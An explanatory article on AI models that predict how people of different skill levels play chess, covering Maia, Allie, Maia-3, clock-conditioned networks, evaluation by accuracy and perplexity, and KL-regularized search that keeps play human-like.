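# Training AI to predict how particular people decide

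## Predicting a decision and finding the best one

Developers of decision-making AI usually train their systems to find the best available action. Researchers in a smaller field train systems to predict what a person would do in the same situation, including any mistakes. The prediction may be for people in general, people of a certain skill level, or one individual whose past decisions are on record. Researchers build such models for survey answers, economic choices and judgements, but the methods are most developed in chess, where the basic ideas are also easiest to explain.

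A chess *engine* is a program built to find the strongest move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and by about 2005 engines were clearly stronger than any human. Two of the strongest today are Stockfish, which searches very quickly through possible continuations, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The strength of both humans and engines is measured by the *Elo rating*, which is calculated from game results. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. This is about 64% for a 100-point lead and about 75% for a 200-point lead.

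Chess engines look for the move a player should make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) instead tried to predict the move a human will make, and then the move a human at a given skill level will make.

### Two training objectives

Predicting a decision and finding the best one both call for a *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. The rule here is usually a neural network. The two tasks differ in what the training rewards.

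An engine is judged by its results. If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the ideal policy is the one with the highest expected score. When one move is better than all the others, that policy plays it with probability 1. AlphaZero approaches this ideal by repeating three steps. Its network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead from them and usually finds a better one, and the network is then trained to reproduce the search's choices.

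For a predictive policy, the record counts. Researchers collect a large number N of situations s in which people acted, together with the action a that each person took. They then adjust the network's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the *cross-entropy loss*:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds more and more as that probability approaches 0. This kind of training, supervised learning on actions recorded from people, is called *behavioural cloning*. If 70% of people in some situation do one thing and 30% do another, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whichever is wiser. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie with this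 loss on 91 million online games, adding terms for the player's thinking time and the outcome of the game.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) showed that one network design can serve both objectives. A version trained on games that the chess engine Leela had played against itself added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Another version, Maia-3, was trained on human games to predict human moves. Both learned to reproduce recorded choices, which came from a search for the best move in Leela's case and from people in Maia-3's.

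### The best move and the likely move

An invented chess position shows how much predicting a player's move can differ from finding the best one. The player to move is in check and has three legal moves: block with a bishop, move the king, or capture the checking piece with the queen. The capture looks natural, but it loses the queen a few moves later for too little in return.

| Move | Winning chance after the move, by the engine | How often weak players choose it | How often strong players choose it |
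|---|---|---|---|
| Block with the bishop | 62% | 20% | 70% |
| Step aside with the king | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Capture with the queen | 40% | 50% | 5% |

The engine ranks the block first regardless of who is playing. A good model of strong players does the same, but a good model of weak players ranks the capture first, even though it lowers the player's winning chance by 22 percentage points. The capture is therefore a *blunder*, which *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) defines as a move that lowers the player's estimated winning probability by more than 10 points relative to the best move. Stepping aside lowers it by 7 points, so it is inferior but not a blunder.

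The loss also distinguishes the two goals. A model whose probabilities match how often the weak players choose each move has an average loss of 1.03 on their moves (with natural logarithms). A model that puts 0.9 on the block, which is the best move, and 0.05 on each alternative has a loss of 2.42. It therefore predicts the weak players' moves worse than a model that puts a third on each move, which has a loss of 1.10.

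Real positions of this sort are common. Jiao and her colleagues collected more than a million of them using Maia-2, a model that takes the player's rating as an input. In each position, the model's predicted move is a blunder at the lowest rating, changes to the engine's best move as the rating rises, and does not change back.

### Measuring a prediction

The usual measure is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. This is easy to understand, but it ignores everything except the model's first choice. If the person played a different move, the prediction counts as a miss whether the model gave that move a probability of 49% or 1%.

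*Perplexity* takes the probabilities into account. Say a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to the moves that people played in three positions. The product is 0.0125, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 0.23. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4.3, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely moves. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, for a model that gives every played move a probability of 1. Perplexity is also the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which is what training minimises.

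Accuracy and the probability a model gives to the human move can change by different amounts, and sometimes in different directions. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) improved accuracy over the earlier Maia models by almost 2 points, while average perplexity fell from 4.67 to 4.07. In *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), a version of the model with extra training on timing often gave more probability to the human move than the plain version did, but was slightly less accurate on the original tests.

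An accuracy figure also depends on which positions the researchers count. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg discard the first ten moves of each game (five by each side), which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. Later work has mostly kept similar rules. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) tested Maia-3 on games from May 2026. The model matched 57.5% of moves under such rules and 55.5% with all positions and faster games included.

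### Why accuracy cannot reach 100%

Tang and colleagues point out that the highest possible accuracy is well below 100%, because even the same player does not always make the same decision in the same position. Different people facing that position also choose different moves, and a model has to name just one. A figure of 57% is therefore better than it may look for a system with millions of games to learn from.

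In the invented position, the model can predict weak players' moves with 50% accuracy at best, which it achieves by always naming the capture. More data would not improve this unless the model also learned something more about the player or the moment. A program that imitated these players perfectly, drawing moves at random with exactly their frequencies, would match a given player's move only 38% of the time (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5²). In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) similarly object that accuracy penalises the natural variation in human play.

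Economists have a precise way to put this. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call the error of the best possible prediction rule the *irreducible error*. They then ask how much of the achievable improvement over a naive rule a model has made:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

A model that predicted the weak players' moves correctly 45% of the time would have an error of 55%. Guessing at random among three moves has an error of 66.7%, and the irreducible error is 50%. The model would therefore remove 11.7 of the 16.7 percentage points of error that can be removed, which makes it 70% complete. In their own data, Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, although its predictions had a large average error. The best model they used for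 how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

Estimating the irreducible error requires many responses to the same problem. Chess seldom provides them, because most positions outside the opening occur only once. Nobody can look up how often people would agree in those positions, so how far 57% is from the true ceiling remains uncertain.

The ceiling also depends on the information the model receives. Some seemingly whimsical decisions are responses to something the model was not shown, such as the clock. Dziwniel and Lu trained two matched networks, only one of which received the players' remaining time and recent pace. The extra input raised accuracy by 0.7 points overall, and by 2.4 points when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) found a larger effect from move history, with accuracy rising by 5.2 points when the last 20 moves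 were added to the current position. Longer histories bring diminishing returns, however. Monroe and colleagues saw a substantial gain from showing their model the seven preceding positions, but no significant further gain from showing it 31.

### Why a weakened engine is a poor substitute

Long before anyone trained networks on human games, chess sites offered beginners a weaker opponent by handicapping a strong engine, usually by limiting how many moves ahead it could search. People can beat the handicapped engine, but it does not necessarily play the moves that people of its strength would play.

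McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version, including those meant to be weak, matched a larger share of moves by 1900-rated players than by 1100-rated players. In almost every case, the strongest version was the best at predicting weak players. The researchers also used early training snapshots of Leela as weak engines, and the strongest snapshot matched 46% of moves. But each snapshot's accuracy barely changed with the players' skill; one matched 40% of moves at ratings of 1100, 1500 and 1900. The Maia models, which the same researchers trained on human games, peaked at just under 53%.

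Newer engines still predict human moves less accurately than models trained on human games. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) compared several programs on 28,000 positions from online games played in September 2026. Stockfish, limited to the player's rating, matched the human's move in 24 to 40% of positions. The three best models trained on human games each matched it in about 57%. The probability they gave to the human's move had a geometric mean of 27 to 28%, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.6.

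Chess engines match human moves as often as they do because people are also trying to play well, so the best move is often the one a person plays. Engines are worse at predicting people's mistakes. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, describes depth-limited Stockfish as playing regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in. But human mistakes are not entirely random, since Maia predicted the exact mistake in more than a quarter of the cases where a player did something as bad as giving away a queen.

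The same is true in the invented position. Choosing randomly among the three moves gives an average winning chance of 52%, but the weak players average 49% because they favor the capture. An engine that usually plays the best move and otherwise plays a random one can't average below 52%, however much randomness its designers add. People fall into the trap because it is attractive, and adding random moves gives the engine no information about what attracts them.

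### Why chess became the test case

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess as a model system, a simple setting for studying a more general problem. They wanted a task at which AI already outperforms people, since a program weaker than its subjects may fail to predict their decisions only because it does not understand the task. A superhuman engine also lets researchers grade each human decision, which is seldom possible in medicine or law.

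The researchers also wanted detailed records of decisions by people of very different abilities. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its users' games with the moves, ratings and clock times, and by 2020 they had played more than a billion games. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 9.1 billion positions from Lichess games. The ratings run from roughly 500 for beginners to 3000 for the strongest humans. Some pairs of Lichess players are 2600 points apart. That gap is equivalent to 13 steps of 200 points, and at each step the stronger player would score about 75% against the weaker one.

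Few other activities provide as much evidence as chess about who decided what, in which circumstances, and how well. A method's success in chess is therefore weak evidence that it will work where records are thin and there is no agreed best answer.

### Whose decision?

The *target* of a prediction may be people in general, people of one skill level, or a single person. Suppose half the players who reach the invented position are weak and half are strong. A model of all of them should give the block 45% and the other two moves 27.5% each. Its first choice would be right 45% of the time, and its probabilities would describe neither group. With a separate model for each group, accuracy rises to 50% on the weak players and 70% on the strong ones, or 60% overall. All three models are *population models*, because they predict the average behaviour of many people.

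An average over many players can still be wrong about any one of them. A weak player who once lost her queen by making a certain capture may never make it again, and only her own games would show this. An *individual model*, fitted to one person's recorded decisions, can pick up such habits. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) found that further training Maia on a particular player's games significantly improved its predictions of that player's moves. The difficulty is that one person has played far fewer games than the 12 million used to train each of the original Maia models.

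## Modelling players of a given skill

Lichess records both players' ratings in every rated game, so skill is the easiest personal characteristic to build into a predictive model. The main models of human chess use ratings differently, but the steps for turning game records into move probabilities are much the same.

### From game records to move probabilities

Lichess sorts games by the time each player starts with, which is about one minute in bullet, 3 to 8 minutes in blitz and 8 to 15 in rapid. Players have a separate rating in each format. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out bullet games because players in them often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. Tang and colleagues concentrated on rapid games for Maia-2, while Allie and Maia-3 were trained on blitz games.

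*UniMaia* describes the usual test filters as a way to reduce noise, but researchers do not always apply them to training data. Monroe and colleagues kept the openings but discarded every position after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, so Maia-3 had no examples of how people move in a rush. Allie's training data included such examples.

Intermediate players dominate the raw data. To even this out, Monroe and colleagues sorted games into 22 rating bins and took at most ten games per bin from each batch of 20,000. Games between very unequal players are rare at every level, because Lichess pairs people of similar strength. Tarun Kumar S trained Otter on 117 million rapid games, but only about 24,000 of them were between a player rated below 1100 and one rated 2000 or more. Tang and colleagues sampled uneven games more often than they occur, so that Maia-2 could learn how people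 play against much stronger or weaker opponents.

The next step is to turn each position into numbers. The usual format is a stack of 8×8 grids, one for each type of piece of each colour, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. A few more grids hold facts the pieces alone do not show, such as whether a player may still castle. The developers also flip the board to the viewpoint of the player to move, so the network does not have to learn every pattern separately for White and Black.

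From these numbers the network computes a score z for each possible move. The program discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training with a cross-entropy loss raises the score of the move the person played. Most of these networks also have a second output that predicts who will win the game.

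### From nine networks to one

In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by training AlphaZero's network design on human games and dropping the tree search. They made nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s, and trained each on 12 million games. The network for the 1500s is used to predict the moves of a player rated 1530.

Unlike weakened engines, each model predicts best for players rated near the band it learned from. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the Maia network for the 1100s matched 51.5% of moves by players rated up to 1600, but only 45.9% of moves by players rated above 2000. The network for the 1900s did better on the stronger group, matching 53.2% of their moves and 48.5% of the weaker group's.

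Because Maia's networks were trained separately, nothing ties one network's predictions to those of the next. Maia might predict that players at one level will find the right move, players at the next level will make a terrible mistake, and players one level higher will get it right again, which is not how people improve. The networks also did not account for the opponent's rating, since McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used only games between players in the same band.

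Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one that takes both ratings as inputs, an approach known as *skill conditioning*. Training produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each rating band. The network first converts the position into *feature maps*, grids of numbers that each pick out some learned pattern on the board. An *attention* layer then combines the maps. It computes a query vector q and a key vector k for every map, and the larger the product of one map's query with another map's key, the more the second contributes to the first. Maia-2 adds the two players' skill vectors to each query, after multiplying them by a learned matrix W:

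q* = q + W·[e_player, e_opponent]

Changing the rating therefore changes which features of the position count most. The features are the same for all players, so games at every level help to train them.

Tang and colleagues measured coherence by counting the positions in which the probability a model gives the correct move rises at every step up in rating. Maia met this criterion in 1% of randomly sampled positions and Maia-2 in 27%. One tiny dip is enough to fail, so many of the 73% of positions where Maia-2 failed may contain only one such dip.

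Merging the nine Maia networks into Maia-2 mainly made predictions more coherent across skill levels, and the gain in accuracy was smaller than the headline figure. Maia-2 scored 53.3%, almost 2 points above the 51.4% for a single Maia network applied to everyone. Tang and colleagues tested three of the nine networks on three skill groups. Picking the best of the three for each group gives Maia an average of 52.4%, which cuts the lead to 0.8 points.

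### The game as a sequence of moves

Zhang and colleagues built Allie like a language model, with moves in place of words. Its network, a transformer with 355 million parameters, started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Allie's input is the list of moves played so far, with no picture of the board, so the network has to work out where the pieces stand. It does this very reliably. In real games, its first choice was legal practically every time. Even in games made of random moves, whose positions are unlike those in its training data, its first choice was legal in 96.6% of the positions with the king in check.

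Two vectors at the start of the sequence represent the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues made each one by mixing two learned vectors, one for a weak player and one for a strong player, in proportion to the player's rating. They did not learn a separate vector for every rating from 500 to 3000, because some ratings have few games and because separate vectors would not reflect that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000.

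Allie also predicts how many seconds a person would think about a position and how likely they are to resign, which it treats as an extra move. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier chess program that modelled either. When Allie plays, it can use the predicted thinking time to decide how much to search ahead.

### Squares as tokens

A transformer processes a series of *tokens*, each a vector. Allie's tokens are moves, but Monroe and colleagues think this is a poor fit for chess. They cite emerging evidence that such networks rebuild the whole board at every token instead of dividing the work among the tokens. In Maia-3 each of the 64 squares is a token, so each token can specialise in its own part of the board.

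Each token encodes what is on its square in the current position and the seven before it, using 12 numbers per position, or 96 in all. Two rating vectors of 128 numbers each, one for the player and one for the opponent, bring the total to 352.

Maia-3 computes the vector for a rating k in the same way as Allie, but places the two learned vectors at ratings of 0 and 5000:

e_k = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

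For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500/5000 = 0.7, so the player's vector is 70% weak and 30% strong. If the first number in the weak vector is 2 and the first in the strong vector is −1, the player's first number is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. For a player rated 1600, the vector is 68% weak and 32% strong, and its first number is 1.04. Every additional 100 points shifts the mixture 2 percentage points towards the strong vector.

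Similar ratings thus get similar vectors, and every training game helps to adjust the same two vectors, which is useful at ratings where games are scarce. Human ratings run from about 500 to 3000, which correspond to mixtures of 90% weak and 40% weak, so no player is represented by either vector alone. Tang and colleagues had preferred a separate vector for each band because behaviour does not change linearly with rating. The mixture also allows for this, because the layers that process the vector are nonlinear. A particular mistake can still disappear quite suddenly at some rating, even though the vector changes linearly.

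Attention between squares also needs information about how the squares are related. Language models use the distance between words, but distance works differently in chess, where a bishop can cross between opposite corners of the board in one move. Monroe and colleagues therefore added *Geometric Attention Bias*. The network uses a compressed summary of the whole position to compute an extra number for each pair of squares, which it adds to that pair's attention score. In one example, the extra numbers for a rook's square were high for the squares a rook's move away. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters reached 55.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 54.7% with a fixed vector that only identifies each square.

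The output is also organised by the squares of the board. The network scores every combination of a starting square and a destination square, 64 × 64 in all, with additional scores for the piece a pawn becomes when it reaches the last rank.

### Accuracy on the same positions

Zhang and colleagues assembled a test of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, and Monroe and colleagues later used it for Maia-3.

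| Model | Parameters | What it receives about the game | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | Current position, with a few earlier ones in the original design | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | Current position | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | All moves so far | 55.9% with search, 55.7% without |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | Current position and seven earlier ones | 57.1% |

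Size alone does not explain Maia-3's lead, since its 5-million-parameter version scored 55.4%, close to Allie, with about a seventieth of the parameters. But part of the 5-point gap between Maia-2 and Maia-3 arises because Maia-2 was trained mainly on rapid games and this test uses blitz games.

GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 53.7% on the same test when given the game as text, better than Maia and Maia-2, which were designed for the task. Zhang and colleagues caution that GPT-3.5 has far more parameters and may have been trained on much more chess.

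Marcus compared his own model, Chessbook-1, with Allie 2.0 and Maia-3 on blitz games played in September 2026, after the models' training data ended. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of moves and the other two each matched 57.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Marcus had an interest in the result, but his model did not score highest.

Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Maia-3, so the near-tie suggests that a much larger network now adds very little on ordinary blitz moves. Allie 2.0 did better on a second set of 30,000 positions from games at every speed, where it led both rivals by about a point in most rating bands.

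All three models predict strong players better than weak ones. Maia-3 matched 48.1% of moves by players rated 600 to 1000 and 62.6% by those rated above 2600. Monroe and colleagues argue that weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so a model soon reaches the limit of how well they can be predicted. Strong players, they say, are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires a better understanding of the position. The researchers' experiments fit this explanation, since enlarging the network improved predictions several times as much for strong play as for weak play.

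### What earlier moves add

Tang and colleagues left earlier positions out of Maia-2's input because, in principle, a player needs only the current position and a few details such as castling rights to choose the best move. They also judged that history has little influence on human decisions. Leaving it out made training faster and let the model work on puzzles that have no preceding game.

Including the seven earlier positions helped more than Monroe and colleagues expected, raising their 5-million-parameter network's accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. Earlier moves can reveal a plan. A player who has just brought two pieces towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack, even if the best move is now on the other side of the board. Most of the improvement came at low ratings, perhaps because a weak player's recent moves also reveal some of what that player tends to overlook.

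Otter's 5.2-point gain from history probably overestimates what a good model would gain. Without history or clock times, Otter matched only 47.6% of moves, while Maia-2, which also uses only the current position, reached 53.3% on a similar set of rapid games. Tarun Kumar S concludes from this that the missing history, not the network's design, limited such models. But it may equally mean that Otter's network made poor use of the position, which left more room for history to improve its predictions.

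In the same experiments, with the clock still available, Otter's accuracy was 54.0% when it was given only the last five moves and 55.2% with the last 20. History and clock times together helped most in the first ten moves of the game, which most tests leave out. There they raised accuracy from 39.5% to 52.1%.

### What the clock adds

Honda (2026) reported on December 2 that a chess AI that is told how much time remains makes more mistakes when time is short, as people do (*チェスAIに時計を見せたら、「残り時間に焦ってミスする傾向」まで学習した。強さよりも“人間くささ”を追究するAI研究*). The description fits an experiment that Dziwniel and Lu published on November 24.

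Maia-3 and the original Allie could not have shown this effect, because Maia-3 has no clock input and Allie's move predictions depend on the game's time limit but not on how much time remains.

Dziwniel and Lu kept Maia-3's design and put four extra tokens in front of the 64 squares. One token gives the time limit, two give the players' remaining times, and one summarises how long the last eight moves took. The matched network without clock information had all these inputs set to zero. Clock information helped more with strong players (0.9 points for those rated 2100 to 2500) than with weak ones (0.6 points for those rated 1200 to 1500). They suggest that strong players manage their time more systematically, which makes its effects easier to learn.

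To study mistakes, they then took positions in which the human player had less than 5% of the starting time left and drew moves at random according to each network's probabilities.

| Who chose the moves | Share that were blunders |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock times | 11.4% |
| Twin without clock times | 9.5% |
| Network with the clock set to show plenty of time | 9.0% |

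The last row is the most informative. Positions reached in time trouble differ from other positions, so a network might identify them from the pieces alone. Here the boards stayed the same and only the time inputs changed, so those inputs caused the extra blunders. The result rests on a single training run of each network.

Honda's headline attributes the mistakes to panic. The network does the same amount of computation whatever the clock shows, but it has learned to predict that people will choose worse moves when they have little time. The experiment cannot show whether they do so because they panic or because they calculate less.

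The table also helps to explain why Otter predicts too few blunders, a weakness that Tarun Kumar S found. He argues that any model that predicts the most common human move will miss rare mistakes. This is true of a model's first choice, because a blunder that 5% of players make will almost never be the most probable move. But the model can still give that blunder a probability of 5%, and moves sampled from its probabilities will then include it about as often as people play it.

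The clock improved predictions of thinking time even more. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The network with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and an otherwise identical network without it predicted 3.1. Dziwniel and Lu also had the network predict a separate time for each possible move, because people recapture a piece quickly but hesitate before a risky sacrifice. When they removed the part that depends on the move, the average error rose from 2.3 to 3.75 seconds. Allie predicts one time for the whole position, and people who played against it complained that it took too long to move when there was only one reasonable option.

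Dziwniel and Lu also trained a 79-million-parameter version and compared it with Maia-3 itself. Under Maia-3's own test rules, which exclude time trouble, the new model led by 0.4 points, but in positions with less than 5% of the starting time left it led by 4.9. Because the two models also differ in their training data, the researchers checked how much of this larger lead came from the clock information. They replaced each position's remaining times and recent pace with those from a random position played under the same time limit, which removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points.

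## From predicting moves to playing like a person

A program that predicts human moves can also play chess. On each turn, it computes how likely a person is to play each legal move, then picks one. Even if its predictions are good, its games may not resemble those of a person with the chosen rating. The resemblance depends heavily on how the program picks its moves, and errors too small to affect an accuracy score can decide a 40-move game.

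### Always playing the most probable move

Suppose 60% of players at some level find the right move in a position, and the other 40% are split among eight different mistakes. A program that always plays the most likely human move gets this position right every time, and over many such positions it makes far fewer mistakes than the players it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues give this as the reason each of the nine original Maia networks plays above its rating band. They compare the network for the 1100s to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out.

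A committee still makes the mistakes that most of its members share. In the invented position, half the weak players capture with the queen, so a program that always plays their most probable move captures every time. This gives it a 40% chance of winning, while the players average 49%. Such a program makes the most common mistakes too often and rarer ones almost never.

Strong players are harder to match. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, agree that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate. But they conclude from the networks' Lichess ratings that the network for players rated in the 1900s plays clearly below that level in everything except bullet games, which contradicts Anderson and colleagues. They point out that bullet leaves people little time to plan, so they have to rely on intuition.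 In slower games strong players calculate ahead, which Maia does not do, and at that level averaging away mistakes may not make up for it.

### Drawing moves at random

The program can instead draw each move at random, using the model's probabilities. If those are right, mistakes of every kind appear as often as they do in human games. A setting called *temperature*, or T, lets the program use either method or something in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 almost always gives the most probable move.

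At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100%. The strong players' 70%, 25% and 5% in the invented position become 88%, 11% and 0.5%, so their blunder almost disappears. For the weak players, the probability of the same blunder rises from 50% to 66%.

Sampling has a different weakness: every error in the small probabilities eventually affects the moves played. Marcus gives the example of a model that puts 95% on the right move and 5% on weird blunders. It will blunder about twice in a 40-move game, with an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of at least one blunder. If real players blundered in only 1% of those positions, two-thirds of their games would contain no blunders.

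This problem barely shows up in the usual measures. The model's accuracy is unaffected, because the right move is still its first choice. If the model gives blunders a 5% probability when the true figure is 1%, its average loss rises by only 0.025, which is about 2% of the roughly 1.28 that the best current models score on blitz games.

Even perfect move probabilities for a group of players would not reproduce how one person plays. Some 1500-rated players are good at endgames and bad at openings, and others are the reverse. Drawing every move from the group's probabilities is like having a different 1500-rated player make each move.

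A program's strength can also drift during a game if it ignores the clock. In severe time trouble, the moves of Dziwniel and Lu's network without clock information lost an average of 14.9 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) less than the human players' moves. The network with clock times came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average.

### Adding search without losing the human policy

Search can supply the calculation that a pure predictor lacks, but unrestricted search would turn the program back into an ordinary engine. The solution is to charge the program for departing from human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that the human policy gives to move a, and Q(a) the value of that move as estimated by search. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

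Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ), where KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a))

The second term uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to moves that are improbable under τ. A larger λ penalises departures from human play more heavily.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution for the general case. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives log π(a) = log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ + a constant. Therefore

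π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose three moves with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and search gives them values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.6, 0.3·e^0.5 = 0.49 and 0.1·e^2.5 = 1.22. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.31, gives the new probabilities.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Value from search | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
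| New policy, λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| New policy, λ = 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| New policy, λ = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as an update of beliefs. The human policy is the prior, and the values are evidence that shifts it. A move that people never play has a prior of zero, so no value can make the program play it. If the human policy is uniform, the formula reduces to the *quantal response* model from economics, in which people choose worse actions less often and have no other habits or preferences.

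### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues applied this idea to Maia using *Monte Carlo tree search*, the method behind AlphaZero. The program explores one line of play at a time. In each position along the line it picks the move with the highest

Q(a) + c·τ(a)·√(total visits)/(visits to a + 1)

When the line reaches a new position, a network estimates who is winning, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there. After a set number of lines, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in the new policy. A larger c keeps the search closer to human moves and gives the estimated values less weight. This search penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(τ‖π), so the exponential formula describes it only loosely. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little in practice.

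The table shows how often the most visited move matched the human's after 50 lines of search. The Go model had learned from professional games.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1100s | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, 1500s | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, 1900s | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

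A small amount of search improves the predictions, but too much makes them worse. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found that search made Maia less accurate, but they used the settings of a standard engine. Search improves predictions most for the strongest chess players, as one would expect if they plan further ahead. It also made the programs much stronger. At some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the same network without search and still predicted people better. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against human players, so it remained unknown how closely the programs matched people's strength.

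Diplomacy needs a different algorithm because its seven players write their orders simultaneously, so the value of an order depends on what the other six do. The program simulates the turn repeatedly, drawing orders for every player and recording how well each alternative would have done. Over many simulations, each player's policy approaches τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the average payoff of a.

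In the version of Diplomacy without negotiation, the program with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders as accurately as a pure imitator and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the program was both stronger than unrestricted search and closer to human play. Two agents trained by self-play matched only 29% and 38% of human orders. In 2022 Meta used a descendant of the algorithm in Cicero, an agent that also negotiated with people in ordinary language.

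In Go, the open-source engine KataGo later gained a network that imitates players of a given strength and era. Carlson (*Matilda*, 2026) notes that KataGo can blend this network into its search to play in a human style. Carlson's own chess program keeps imitation and search separate. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network trained on human games learns how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the loss fell by only about half a percent. The improvement was largest when Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player avoided, which suggests that the engine's evaluations stand in for the player's calculation.

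Carlson also found that declared bots and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules had made between 76% and 98% of the moves in his unfiltered samples above 3000. He removed them because a model trained on the raw games would largely have learned to imitate engines.

### Allie's adaptive search

People calculate more deeply on some moves than on others, so Zhang and colleagues made Allie search more when it predicts that a person would think longer. The number of lines it explores is the predicted time multiplied by a constant, which they set so that the average is 50. If the average predicted time were 5 seconds, a one-second recapture would get 10 lines and a 20-second decision would get 200. Allie learned both its move probabilities and its estimates of who is winning from human games, without a chess engine.

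Zhang and colleagues then put several programs on Lichess, where the programs played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The researchers grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and calculated each program's performance rating against each band. The *skill calibration error* is the gap between that rating and the opponents' average rating. The researchers set the version of Allie that always played the most probable move to a rating of 2500. All the other programs adjusted to the opponent's rating.

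| Program | Average error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, most probable move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, sampled moves | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 lines on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

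Sampling worked best against the weakest players, where search made Allie slightly too strong. It did badly against strong players, scoring only 11% against those rated above 2400. A version of Allie that always played the most probable move still lost three-quarters of its games against that group, even with its rating set to 2500.

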